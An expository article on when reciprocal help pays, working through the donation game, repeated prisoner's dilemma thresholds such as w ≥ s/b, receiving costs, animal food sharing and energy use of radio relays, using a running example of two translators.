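# Benefit-to-cost thresholds for reciprocal help between two parties

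## What does it mean for an exchange of help to pay?

In reciprocal help, two parties do each other favours, each bearing some cost and expecting the other to do the same. Examples include colleagues reading each other's drafts and birds helping their neighbours fight an owl. Biologists, economists and political scientists study such arrangements with a small family of mathematical models. The main comparison in nearly all of these models is between a favour's value to the recipient and its cost to the giver.

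Suppose two freelance translators check each other's work before it goes to a client. A check spares the author ten hours of later corrections and takes the checker four hours. The author then needs three hours to read the comments and decide which to accept. The benefit b is therefore 10, the sending cost s is 4 and the receiving cost r is 3. The check's net value to the author is v = b − r = 7. If each translator checks one text for the other, each gains 7 hours and spends 4, which leaves each with a surplus of b − r − s = 3 hours.

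Most papers write the sending cost as c and leave out the receiving cost r. This is equivalent to setting r to zero, so the surplus is b − c.

### Worth having, and worth keeping up

The exchange leaves both translators better off than they would be without it if b exceeds s + r, and here 10 exceeds 7. That doesn't settle whether a translator whose own text has just come back corrected will go on to spend four hours on the partner's. By then the translator already has a net gain of 7 and keeps it whether or not they return the favour. The surplus of 3 from the full exchange therefore gives no reason by itself to return anything.

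Under the accounting condition, each party compares what it receives with what it gives up, so the two need no common scale. One translator could count in hours and the other in money, and the exchange would be worthwhile as long as each received more than they gave up on their own scale.

The condition can also fail when every favour is welcome. Suppose the checker's comments are so untidy that the author needs 7 hours to work through them. The net value of a check drops to 3 hours, so an author would still accept a free one. But in an exchange, each side spends 4 hours to gain 3. Both lose an hour every time and would do better to stop, even though the benefit of 10 hours is still two and a half times the sending cost.

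### The donation game

The donation game is the usual tool for studying whether a party will keep giving. Two players choose at the same time whether to give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, or do nothing. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, introduce the game with two men, John and Bill, each of whom produces a blood factor that the other lacks. If both donate, each gets b − c. If neither donates, both get nothing. If only one donates, he loses c and the other gains b.

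Adding a receiving cost changes one thing. Whoever receives help gets v instead of b, because r falls due only when help arrives. The payoffs to one player, with the translators' numbers, are then these:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | b − r − s = 3 | −s = −4 |
| **Player refuses** | b − r = 7 | 0 |

If the partner helps, the player ends with 3 by helping in return and 7 by refusing. If the partner refuses, the player ends with −4 by helping and 0 by refusing. Refusal is better by exactly 4 in both cases because the player's choice affects only whether they bear the sending cost, while what they receive depends on the partner. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both refuse, and each will end with 0 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had helped. Mutual refusal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair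 of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

This makes the donation game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Game theorists define the dilemma by four payoffs, known as the temptation T for refusing a partner who helps, the reward R for mutual help, the punishment P for mutual refusal, and the sucker's payoff S for helping a partner who refuses. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and here the order is 7 > 3 > 0 > −4. T > R and P > S hold whenever helping has any cost, but R > P holds only when b exceeds s + r, which is the accounting condition. When that condition fails, there is no dilemma, because refusing is best both for each player and for the pair.

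Definitions of the prisoner's dilemma often also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. In the donation game, T + S equals R, so this requirement holds whenever there is a surplus. Over two rounds, the translators would each earn 6 by helping every time and 3 by alternating.

Papers on the donation game commonly include b > c in its definition, as *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) and *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) both do. This is convenient, but it assumes that the answer to the first of the two questions is yes. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) examines the boundary, where b = c. In a population playing this game, the average payoff per interaction equals b − c multiplied by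 the share of occasions on which players help. If the translators helped each other half the time, each would average 1.5 a round. As the cost approaches the benefit, the payoff from any amount of helping approaches zero, and the paper describes b/c = 1 as the exact point where the surplus that reciprocity could enforce disappears. With a receiving cost, that point moves to b = s + r.

Iyer and Killingback contrast the donation game with the snowdrift game, in which two people sit in a car behind a blocked road and either can get out and shovel. Whoever shovels gets home too. If one person stays put, the other gets b − c by shovelling alone, which is better than sitting there all night, so a self-interested person will shovel. In the donation game, the whole benefit goes to the other person, so the helper gains only if that person helps in return.

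### Repetition

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two often cooperated. Repetition changes the problem because a player can decide whether to help based on what the partner did before. A player who refuses to help still saves 4 today, but may lose the benefit of 7 from the partner's help tomorrow.

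Players who reason perfectly have no reason to help each other if they know which round is the last. Suppose both know it is round 100. Neither has a reason to help in that round, so nothing done in round 99 can affect it. Neither then has a reason to help in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The standard model avoids this by leaving the end open. After each round, the same two parties meet again with probability w, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. Economists often replace w with a discount factor on future payoffs, which has the same role in the formulas.

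With w at 0.9, two translators who always help each other can each expect 30 hours of surplus over the whole relationship. A translator who takes one check, gives none and never gets another gains 7. Whether a partnership survives depends on comparisons like this one, which involve both b/s and w. The accounting condition stays the same, because if each round of mutual help loses an hour, a longer relationship loses more hours.

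Direct reciprocity means helping a particular partner on condition that the same partner helps in return. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, illustrate it with an experiment on pied flycatchers that Krams and colleagues published in 2008. An owl appeared near a nest, and the parents attacked it. One neighbouring pair joined in and another did not. An hour later, an owl appeared at both neighbours' nests. Of 32 pairs tested, 30 flew to the neighbours who had helped them, 2 stayed at home and none went to the neighbours who had stayed away. Stevens and Duque distinguish this from indirect reciprocity, in which a third party who saw the help repays it, and from generalised reciprocity, in which an animal that has received help then helps whoever comes next. Neither requires the original helper and receiver to meet again.

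### Where the surplus comes from

The donation game takes b and s as given, so it does not explain why a favour can be worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. This needs some explanation because, if the two parties and their circumstances were identical, one might expect the two values to be equal.

One source of surplus is a difference in what the parties can do or have. The blood factors are a pure case, since Bill cannot make what John makes. Similarly, a translator who grew up with the target language will catch in minutes an error that the author could miss after an afternoon of looking. This kind of surplus doesn't depend on a change in anyone's circumstances, so it is there every time the two meet.

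Timing can also make help worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. A translator gives up little by spending four hours of a slack week checking a colleague's work, but a check on the eve of a deadline may save the colleague's contract. If one translator's slack weeks fall in the other's busy weeks, each can help when they have time to spare and get help when they are short of it. Whether their schedules line up this way is partly luck.

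Diminishing returns explain many cases of this second kind. The more someone has of a good, the less one more unit is worth to them, so moving a unit from a party with plenty to a party with little raises the total value. Suppose the value of food to an animal is the square root of the amount it holds. If an animal holding 9 units gives 3 to an animal holding 1, the giver falls from √9 = 3 to √6 = 2.45, a cost of 0.55, and the receiver rises from √1 = 1 to √4 = 2, a benefit of 1.00. If both animals start with 5 units, the same gift lowers the total value, because the giver falls from 2.24 to 1.41, a cost of 0.82, while the receiver rises from 2.24 to 2.83, a benefit of only 0.59.

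| Giver holds | Receiver holds | Gift | Cost to giver | Benefit to receiver | Benefit ÷ cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.72 | −0.23 |

Every row uses the same food and the same curve, and only the starting positions and the size of the gift differ. The ratio of benefit to cost is highest for the smallest gift and falls steadily as the gift grows, while the surplus rises until the two hold equal amounts, at a gift of 4. A pair that wants the largest surplus from a single transfer will therefore not choose the one with the highest ratio. The surpluses are also small. These figures leave out any receiving cost, and for the gift of 3, a receiving cost of 0.45, in the same units of value,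 would use up the whole surplus.

### Why sharing a resource is a hard case

Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007) argue in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing* that if fitness rises in a straight line with food, losing a unit of food lowers one animal's fitness by exactly as much as gaining it raises another's. The ratio of benefit to cost is then 1, and sharing cannot produce a net gain, whatever the other conditions. If the curve flattens at the top, the benefit can exceed the cost, but only between animals at different points on the curve. Researchers have found flattening curves in species as different as fruit flies and bushcrickets. In some other species, though, the curve is nearly straight over the range of food amounts that animals actually encounter.

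A difference in holdings is enough to make one gift efficient, but reciprocity requires the difference to reverse. If the animal with 9 always has 9 and the animal with 1 always has 1, the poor one cannot return 3 units. If it gives its only unit, it loses 1.00 and its rich partner gains 0.16. The rich animal can never recover through return gifts the 0.55 it gave up, so it has no selfish reason to begin. A bad season that affects everyone equally does not create the conditions for reciprocity either, because both animals' holdings fall together and no gap opens between them.

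Whitlock and colleagues put this into a model. In each round an animal is in high or low status, where high status means that a little more or less food hardly matters to it. Food passes only from a high-status animal to a low-status one. "Cheaters" never give. "Discriminators" do, except to a partner they remember as having refused them in the round before, when the positions were the other way round. A population of discriminators can keep cheaters out if

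s/b < σ² × m × f

where s and b are, as before, the sending cost and the benefit. Here σ is the chance that an animal survives and stays in the area until the next round (squared, because both must), m is the chance that a discriminator remembers a refusal, and f is the probability that a pair now standing high and low stood low and high one round earlier. The product on the right is the probability that the partner will repay a gift in the very next round.

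The formula for f shows how demanding the reversal is. If a fresh coin toss settles each animal's status every round, f is one quarter, and the benefit must be more than four times the cost even with certain survival and perfect memory. With a 95 per cent chance of survival and a memory that works nine times in ten, the threshold rises to about 4.9. If status tends to last, with one chance in ten of changing between rounds, f drops to one hundredth and the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost. The gift of 3 in the square-root example has a ratio of only 1.82, well below these thresholds. On that curve, the ratio for a very small gift is the square root of the ratio of the two holdings, so the giver would need more than sixteen times as much food as the receiver to get above 4.

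Numbers like these depend heavily on the assumption that discriminators hold a grudge for only one round, so a cheater who refuses to help and then stays rich for a while goes unpunished. Whitlock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer memory would make reciprocity more advantageous. If both animals were certain to survive, and a discriminator who was refused never gave to that partner again, any positive surplus would be enough, provided the two kept switching between richer and poorer. That last condition is needed however long the memory, because sharing with a partner who will never be the richer one brings no return.

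Whitlock and colleagues list six requirements for reciprocal food sharing. The food must be worth more to one animal than to the other at a given moment, and these positions must reverse often. Both animals must expect to gain overall. They must remember who refused, live long enough to be repaid, and live among other discriminators who will repay them. Sharing among relatives needs only the first requirement, because a gift that helps a relative's offspring survive spreads the giver's genes whether or not anyone repays it. Whitlock and colleagues therefore expected food sharing to be common among kin and rare among unrelated animals. They interpreted the field evidence as supporting this, with vampire bats and chimpanzees as the only well-supported exceptions outside humans.

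Carter (2014) disputes that reading in *The reciprocity controversy*, arguing that those who deny reciprocity in animals tend to define it so narrowly that almost nothing could qualify, for instance by looking only for short-term exchanges with a single partner. Carter holds that organisms from fungi to primates adjust what they invest in a partner to what they get back. The dispute is partly about what counts as reciprocity, and it does not affect the calculation for a single resource on a single curve.

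Whitlock and colleagues point out that this arithmetic applies only when both parties trade the same good. If one animal has plenty of one food and its partner has plenty of another, each can give what it has plenty of and receive what it is short of, even if neither animal's supply changes. Repaying food with something other than food works the same way. Whitlock and colleagues cite much better evidence of reciprocity in grooming, alliances and egg trading between hermaphroditic worms than in food sharing. The translators can benefit in this way too, as long as each is good at something the other is not. If their skills are identical, they need their busy weeks to fall at different times.

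An exchange of food also has to be better than alternatives such as storing the surplus. An animal can cache food or store it as body fat and use it later, without relying on a neighbour to remember the favour. Where an animal loses little by storing food, sharing should be compared with storage, and the gain from sharing is smaller than it appears from the table.

### Where the idea came from

Research on reciprocal help began with a puzzle in biology. Natural selection favours traits that raise an individual's own reproduction, so costly help to others should die out. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained help among relatives through the genes they share, but this left help between unrelated individuals unexplained. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) explained it by arguing that the helper gets back more than the help cost when the roles are later reversed.

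As Stevens and Duque summarise it, Trivers set two main conditions: the benefit to the recipient must outweigh the cost to the helper, so that both have gained after one reversal of roles, and the probability of repayment must be high. Repayment is more likely when there are many occasions for help, the same individuals meet repeatedly, and roles reverse often enough for each to spend about as much time receiving as giving. The first condition is the accounting condition with r set to zero. Whitlock and colleagues later quantified the reversal of roles.

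Trivers first called the paper "The Evolution of Delayed Return Altruism", and changed the title at the suggestion of Hamilton, who was reviewing it. The word "altruism" has caused trouble ever since, because biologists now mostly reserve it for acts that lower the actor's reproductive success over a whole lifetime. Helping a partner who later gives back more than the actor gave up raises that success, so Whitlock and colleagues write "reciprocity" instead.

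Trivers had given conditions without saying how high the probability of repayment had to be. Ten years later, Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study the problem in "The Evolution of Cooperation". They examined tit-for-tat, the strategy of helping first and then copying the partner's last move, which Stevens and Duque call the first formal model of reciprocal altruism. In *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) says they found that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and last among egoists with no central authority, "provided the shadow of the future is long enough". The model represents the length of that shadow as w, and how large w must be depends on the benefit and the costs.

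## How large must the benefit be when the partner might not return?

A translator who corrects a colleague's text today may not meet that colleague again, because the colleague may retire, move away or find someone else to work with. How much this matters depends on the benefit and cost of a check. The calculation is easiest when r, the cost of receiving help, is zero, so suppose for now that the translator whose text was checked can take in the comments at a glance (a positive r raises the thresholds). Each translator's payoff is then 6 for mutual help, 10 for refusing a partner who helps, −4 for helping a partner who refuses, and 0 for mutual refusal.

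### Helping for ever or refusing once

Imagine that the partner follows grim trigger, which means helping until the other side once fails to help and then never helping again. A translator who always helps such a partner earns b − s in the first round, the same in the second round if there is one, and so on. The chance of reaching the second round is w, the chance of reaching the third is w², and the expected total is

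(b − s)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − s)/(1 − w).

A translator who refuses in the first round gets b. The partner never helps again, so the translator does best to keep refusing, and later rounds are worth 0. Delaying the refusal doesn't change the comparison, because if the partnership is still running in round five, the chance of a further round is still w and the choice is the same as in round one.

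Helping for ever is therefore at least as good as refusing when

(b − s)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − s ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to wb ≥ s. The threshold is then

w ≥ s/b, or equivalently b/s ≥ 1/w.

With b = 10 and s = 4, w must be at least 0.4. This threshold is low, since partnerships with w = 0.4 last 1.67 rounds on average and six in ten end after a single exchange. Refusing saves 4 hours for certain but gives up 6 hours in every later round. There is an average of two thirds of a later round, so the expected loss is also 4 hours.

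| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Smallest b/s | Smallest benefit when s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 4.04 |

As w approaches 1, the smallest ratio also approaches 1, so the threshold approaches the accounting condition that b must exceed s. The required benefit falls fastest when few rounds are expected. Raising the expected number of rounds from 1.25 to 5 reduces the required benefit from 20 hours to 5, while raising it from 10 to 100 reduces the benefit by less than half an hour.

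A partnership can also fall below the threshold when the benefit and cost stay the same but the partners become less likely to deal with each other again. In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod describes a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy. Even its best customers start refusing to pay, complaining of defects or late delivery, because they don't expect to do business with it again. His example of a rising w, the probability of another interaction, is the United States Congress, where turnover at each two-yearly election fell from about 40 per cent in the republic's first forty years to about 20 per cent or less. If two members traded one favour per Congress, and each kept their seat independently of the other, w would have risen from 0.36 to 0.64, and the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio would have dropped from 2.8 to 1.6.

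In his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, Trivers credits Hamilton with an early version of the inequality, written in prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Two altruists who play n rounds together each earn nR. A cheat whose partner stops helping after the first offence earns T + (n − 1)P. The altruists do better unless T is far above R or n is small. In the donation game, Hamilton's condition becomes n > b/(b − s), or n > 1.67 for the translators. Replacing n with the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), gives w > s/b.

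*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) made the short form, w > c/b, standard. Nowak derives it by comparing tit-for-tat with always defect, and presents it with four other rules of similar form. One of these is Hamilton's rule for relatives, which uses the degree of relatedness in place of w. When the condition w > c/b holds, established reciprocators can resist refusers. Nowak gives stricter ratios for reciprocity to spread.

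### Tit-for-tat gives the same figure

In the donation game, grim trigger and tit-for-tat have the same benefit-to-cost threshold for any given chance that the partner returns, even though tit-for-tat punishes less. A grim trigger player never helps again after one refusal, while a tit-for-tat player refuses once for each refusal and then goes back to helping.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, permanent refusal earns b once and 0 afterwards, exactly as it does against grim trigger, so it fails to pay under the same condition. The other obvious temptation is to refuse once and then return to helping. The translator gets b in the round of the refusal. In the next round the translator helps while the partner retaliates, which costs s, and from then on both help again. Only those two rounds differ from unbroken help, so the comparison is

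(b − s) + w(b − s) ≥ b − ws,

which again reduces to wb ≥ s. At w = 0.4, both sides come to 8.4 hours.

Northwestern University's course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also cover a player who refuses several times in a row before returning. Their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are those of a donation game with b = 2 and s = 1, with one point added to each. All the checks give a threshold of one half, which is s/b.

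They agree because the payoffs from separate acts of help add together in the donation game. When the partner plays tit-for-tat, each act costs s now and brings b one round later with probability w, so it adds wb − s to the expected total, whatever the player did before or does next. The player therefore does best by always helping if wb − s is positive and by never helping if it is negative.

Tit-for-tat needs only one round of retaliation because the offender must help in that round, without getting anything back, before the partner helps again, and so loses the full 10 hours. If both sides instead stop helping for a fixed number of rounds and then start again, the offender loses only the surplus of 6 hours in each of those rounds. A one-round stoppage deters refusal only if w is at least 0.67. The minimum w falls to 0.46 with two rounds and 0.42 with three, and it approaches 0.40 as the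 stoppage gets longer.

### Other payoffs

The comparison with grim trigger works for any prisoner's dilemma. Helping for ever earns R in every round, and refusing earns T once and P from then on. Helping is at least as good when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains by refusing to help a partner who helps. The denominator is how much the refuser's payoff falls once the partner stops helping too. In the donation game, T = b, R = b − s and P = 0, so the formula gives s/b. Because the formula uses only differences between payoffs, adding a point to every payoff, as the Northwestern notes do, does not change the threshold.

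No strategy that begins by helping can lower this threshold. In Axelrod's proof, two players who share a strategy can average at most R per round, while a player who always refuses gets T in the first round against that strategy and at least P in every later round. If w is below (T − R)/(T − P), the refuser does better whatever the strategy does after the first round.

Tit-for-tat can require more than this minimum in games other than the donation game. A tit-for-tat player responds only to the last move, so a challenger gains nothing from a repeating pattern longer than two moves. Axelrod therefore checks only constant refusal and the alternation of refusing and helping, and finds that w must be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With his usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are one half and two thirds. At w = 0.6, constant help earns 7.5 against a tit-for-tat partner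 and constant refusal earns 6.5, but alternation earns 7.8. Grim trigger would sustain cooperation at this w, but tit-for-tat would not. In the donation game, T − P and R − S both equal b, so the two conditions coincide.

### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

The analysis so far assumes that a partner who is refused help will retaliate. This assumption is enough for a Nash equilibrium, which does not require that the partner would want to retaliate after being refused.

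Suppose w is 0.9 and one translator skips a check, then goes back to tit-for-tat. Under tit-for-tat, the wronged translator now refuses. The offender helps in that same round, copying the help that came in the round before. In the following round they swap places, and they go on taking turns to help and refuse for as long as the partnership lasts. For the wronged translator, this is worth

(b − ws)/(1 − w²) = 33.7 hours.

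Helping despite the offence restores mutual help at once, which is worth 60 hours. An offender who can work this out has little reason to expect the other party to withhold help in response.

Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only if w is no higher than s/b, but deterring the refusal requires w to be no lower than s/b, so both conditions hold only when w equals s/b. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* calls this an unrealistic knife-edge condition. Sigmund (1998) makes the same point in *The Social Life of Automata* with two rounds and no discounting, where a wronged player gets 2R by forgiving, which is more than the T + S from retaliating and then being refused in turn.

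Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that rules out threats of this kind. A subgame is the rest of the game from any given point onwards, even one that players reach only if somebody departs from the plan. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are still best replies to each other in every subgame. A theorem shows that, instead of checking every possible change of plan, it is enough to check whether a player could gain at any point by changing one action there and then returning to the strategy.

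Grim trigger fails this test too. As it is usually defined, a player responds only to what the partner does. A translator who has just refused, but whose partner has always helped, is therefore supposed to help in the next round, wasting 4 hours on a partner who is certain to refuse. University of Helsinki's *Repeated games* (2005) and the Northwestern notes both fix this by having a refusal by either side end all help for good. Neither player can then gain by helping alone after a refusal, and the threat is credible whenever w is at least s/b.

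This threat is still strange, because carrying it out at w = 0.9 would lose each translator 60 hours of expected surplus, and both would prefer to forget the offence and start again. Subgame perfection requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, so it allows punishments that both would agree to cancel.

Sigmund describes a less wasteful repair that keeps most of tit-for-tat. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden introduced in 1986, gives each player a good or bad standing. A player who refuses without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by helping. A player in good standing can refuse a partner in bad standing without losing their own. The offender therefore helps once while the partner refuses, and after that both help again. The wronged translator gains by retaliating, because refusing saves 4 hours and provokes no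 further refusals. The offender could also save 4 hours by refusing, but would lose 10 in the next round when the partner refused again, so helping is worthwhile if w is at least s/b. Credible punishment therefore does not raise the threshold above 0.4 in the donation game.

### When both know which round is the last

Game theorists call the argument that help breaks down in a partnership of exactly a hundred rounds "backward induction" because it starts from the final decision and works back to the first. In the last round, the chance of another is zero, so w ≥ s/b fails however large the benefit is, even for a check worth a thousand hours. Every earlier round is certain to be followed by another, but that sustains help only if the outcome of the next round depends on this one.

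Whether two partners have reason to help each other depends much more on whether they know which round is the last than on how many rounds they expect. Two perfectly rational translators have no reason to help each other over a hundred rounds with a known end, but an expected 1.67 rounds can be enough if the end is open. When the probability of another round, w, is constant, there is no known final round from which to start the argument against helping. Hamilton College's *Game Theory* gives this as the reason strategies that reward help and punish refusal can be consistent with backward induction.

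Uncertainty about when the partnership will end is not enough to sustain help if both partners know the last round it could reach. Suppose the translators might part at any time, but both know that one of them will retire after round 20 at the latest. If they reach round 20, they will both refuse to help. Nothing they do in round 19 can change that, so they will refuse in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as before.

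Hamilton's version of the inequality has a fixed number of rounds, yet cooperation does not break down, because the inequality compares two fixed strategies and neither counts how many rounds are left. An altruist that could count would do better to cheat in the last round.

Even calculating players can sometimes cooperate when they know when the game will end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that this is possible in a long game if there is a slight chance that each player's payoffs are not the ordinary ones. For example, if a translator might be someone who likes returning favours, even one who doesn't can benefit from keeping up that impression until the end is close.

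### What else can happen above the threshold

When w exceeds s/b, lasting mutual help is one equilibrium among many. Two translators who each expect the other to refuse will both refuse, and neither can do better by helping alone, because helping would take 4 hours and the other would still refuse. Axelrod proves that always defecting is stable in this sense for every value of w and every set of prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so neither a larger benefit nor a longer partnership removes this equilibrium.

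In the Northwestern notes, the folk theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma describes the range of average payoffs per round that players can get in equilibrium. No equilibrium gives a player less than mutual refusal would, because a player can always secure that much by refusing. Any feasible combination of averages that gives both players more than this can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium if w is high enough.

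Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose one translator helps in every round and the other only in odd-numbered rounds, and both understand that any departure from this pattern will end all help for good. Over two rounds, the first translator receives one check and gives two, for a net gain of 2 hours, while the second receives two and gives one, for a net gain of 16. An equal exchange would give each of them 12. The first translator is most tempted to quit in a round when the second is helping. Quitting then brings 10 hours, while continuing is worth 12.6 at w = 0.9. The arrangement is an equilibrium for any w above about 0.86.

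Passing the threshold s/b therefore makes mutual help possible, but not the predicted outcome. Two self-interested translators have no reason to start helping each other below it, and above it their choices depend on what each expects the other to do. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* goes further and does not accept discounting, infinite repetition or an uncertain end as a satisfactory solution to the problem that repetition alone seems to change so little.

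## How does the cost of receiving change the threshold?

The threshold w ≥ s/b applies when a check's comments take no time to read. The translators need three hours to read theirs, and how those hours change the threshold depends on who spends them and whether a translator can avoid them by refusing to help. Including the reading time r in the standard payoffs and applying the formula for any prisoner's dilemma, w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), gives a different threshold for each arrangement.

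### When the receiver pays on delivery

An author spends time reading comments only when there are comments to read. A translator who refuses to help saves the sending cost of 4 and later loses the net value of 7, so the threshold is

w ≥ s/(b − r) = 4/7 = 0.57.

The partnership now has to last 2.33 rounds on average, compared with 1.67 when reading takes no time. The only change to the formula is that the net value v = b − r replaces b, so the earlier results still hold with that substitution, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger still share a threshold.

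Solving for the benefit gives

b ≥ r + s/w.

The receiving cost counts at face value because it arises only when the benefit does. The sending cost counts for more because the helper bears it now for certain and gets a return only if there is another round. If the chance of another round, w, is one half, the 4 hours of checking count as 8 and the 3 hours of reading count as 3, so a check must be worth 11 hours. The translators' check is worth 10, which is too little, although it would be more than enough if the comments took no time to read. At this w, cutting an hour from the checking lowers the required benefit by two hours, while cutting an hour from the reading lowers it by one.

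### When the helper pays

Some kinds of help begin with the helper taking something in. Suppose the comments take no time to read, but the checker must first spend 3 hours studying the client's instructions. A round of mutual help still leaves each translator with 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 hours. But a translator who refuses now saves 7 hours instead of 4, and the threshold becomes

w ≥ (s + r)/b = 7/10 = 0.70.

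The required benefit is (s + r)/w, which is 14 hours when w is one half.

Whenever there is a surplus, this threshold is higher than the one for a receiver who bears the cost on delivery. Moving a cost from the receiver to the helper leaves the surplus unchanged but gives the helper more to gain by refusing. If the translators shift the 3 hours from receiver to helper one at a time, the smallest w rises from 0.57 to 0.63, 0.67 and then 0.70.

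A similar problem arises if the checker could spend an extra hour making the comments easier to read. The surplus grows if this saves the author more than one hour, but the threshold falls only if it saves more than 1.75 hours. If it saves 1.5 hours, the surplus rises from 3 to 3.5 hours, but the exchange becomes slightly harder to keep up because the smallest w also rises, from 0.57 to 0.59.

These figures assume that a checker who refuses never opens the client's instructions. If the checker instead has to read them before deciding whether to help, the 3 hours are spent either way, and refusing saves only the 4 hours of checking. If the two translators also stop sending each other instructions once help has ended, the threshold returns to s/(b − r), or 0.57, even though the helper now spends the 3 hours reading.

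### When both keep paying after help has ended

A receiving cost can also continue whether or not any help arrives. Suppose both translators subscribe to a shared editing service, at a price that each values at 3 hours a round, and neither can cancel. Mutual help is then worth 3 a round, refusing a helpful partner is worth 7, and mutual refusal is worth −3. The subscription lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it disappears from the differences and leaves

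w ≥ s/b = 4/10 = 0.40.

This is the threshold for help that costs nothing to receive, but it applies only to translators who have already subscribed. Subscribing is worthwhile only if b exceeds s + r. If the subscription cost 7 hours a round, two subscribers would each lose 1 hour a round if they helped each other and 7 if they refused. They could keep helping each other at any w above 0.40, even though both would have been better off not subscribing.

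If both parties could cancel their subscriptions as soon as help ended, mutual refusal would be worth 0 again and the threshold would go back to 0.57. The low threshold therefore depends on both having to keep paying after help ends. Some of the costs of watching and remembering a partner may also continue after help ends.

### Why a surplus is enough only in a very long partnership

The table shows the smallest benefit that supports help when s = 4 and r = 3. The last column includes the condition for joining, so its figure is the larger of s/w and s + r.

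| Chance of another round (w) | Receiver pays on delivery | Helper pays | Both always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.0 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.75 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.44 | 7.78 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.04 | 7.07 | 7.0 |

As w approaches 1, the required benefit approaches s + r = 7 hours, whether the receiver or the helper spends the r hours. Any benefit above 7 hours is therefore enough for some w below 1, but a small surplus requires a very long partnership. If a check is worth 7.1 hours, each translator gains 0.1 hours per round. The partnership must last 41 rounds on average if the receiver spends the r hours on delivery, and 71 if the helper spends them.

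A long partnership can lower the translators' threshold ratio of benefit to sending cost to 1 + r/s, or 1.75, but no further. Without a receiving cost, the threshold could fall to 1.

### Radio relays

Wireless networks are a useful test because engineers can measure sending and receiving in the same unit, energy. A battery-powered sensor may have to report its readings to a distant base station. The energy needed to send over a distance d is proportional to d^α. The path loss exponent, α, is usually between 2 and 5 and is higher where the surroundings weaken the signal faster. Two short hops can therefore use much less transmission energy than one long one, but the sensor in the middle, called a relay, also uses energy to receive the message before passing it on.

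Fedor and Collier, in *On the problem of energy efficiency of multi-hop vs one-hop routing*, worked out when a relay reduces the total energy used along a route. They expressed the energy needed to receive a message as t, the distance over which sending it would use the same amount. With α = 2, the route must be longer than 1.41t before any relay can save energy. With α = 4, it need only be longer than 1.03t. The best place for the relay is halfway. On a 150-metre route with α = 2 and t = 70 metres, a relay less than 19 metres from either end wastes energy.

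This calculation adds up everyone's energy, so it corresponds to the accounting condition, b > s + r, and leaves aside whether the relay's owner would agree to help. A relay at the halfway point saves the most energy overall, but its owner does not have the strongest incentive to help. Take a 10-metre route with α = 4, where receiving uses 100 units and one unit is the energy needed to send over one metre. A relay 5 metres along saves the sender 9,375 units and uses 725. At 8 metres along, it saves 5,904 and uses only 116. If two parties relay for each other from matching positions, moving both relays from 5 to 8 metres lowers the surplus by a third but also lowers the smallest w from 0.08 to 0.02.

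Receiving accounted for a large share of the energy used by the equipment that Fedor and Collier examined. Four commercial radio modules drew between 18.8 and 55 milliamps while receiving, and receiving could use more power than transmitting. They also tested the theory with ten sensors in a line, measuring how the signal weakened and calculating the energy a stronger radio would use. The shortest hop at which relaying saved energy was 12 metres, close to the 13.5 metres the theory predicted.

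### Two owners on one site

If one owner controls every sensor, reducing the sensors' total energy use is enough. In *Cooperative Packet Forwarding in Multi-Domain Sensor Networks*, Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán studied sites shared by two owners, as a haulage firm's tracking sensors might share a warehouse with the building's own. They looked for cases in which each owner would choose to forward the other's messages without payment or outside enforcement.

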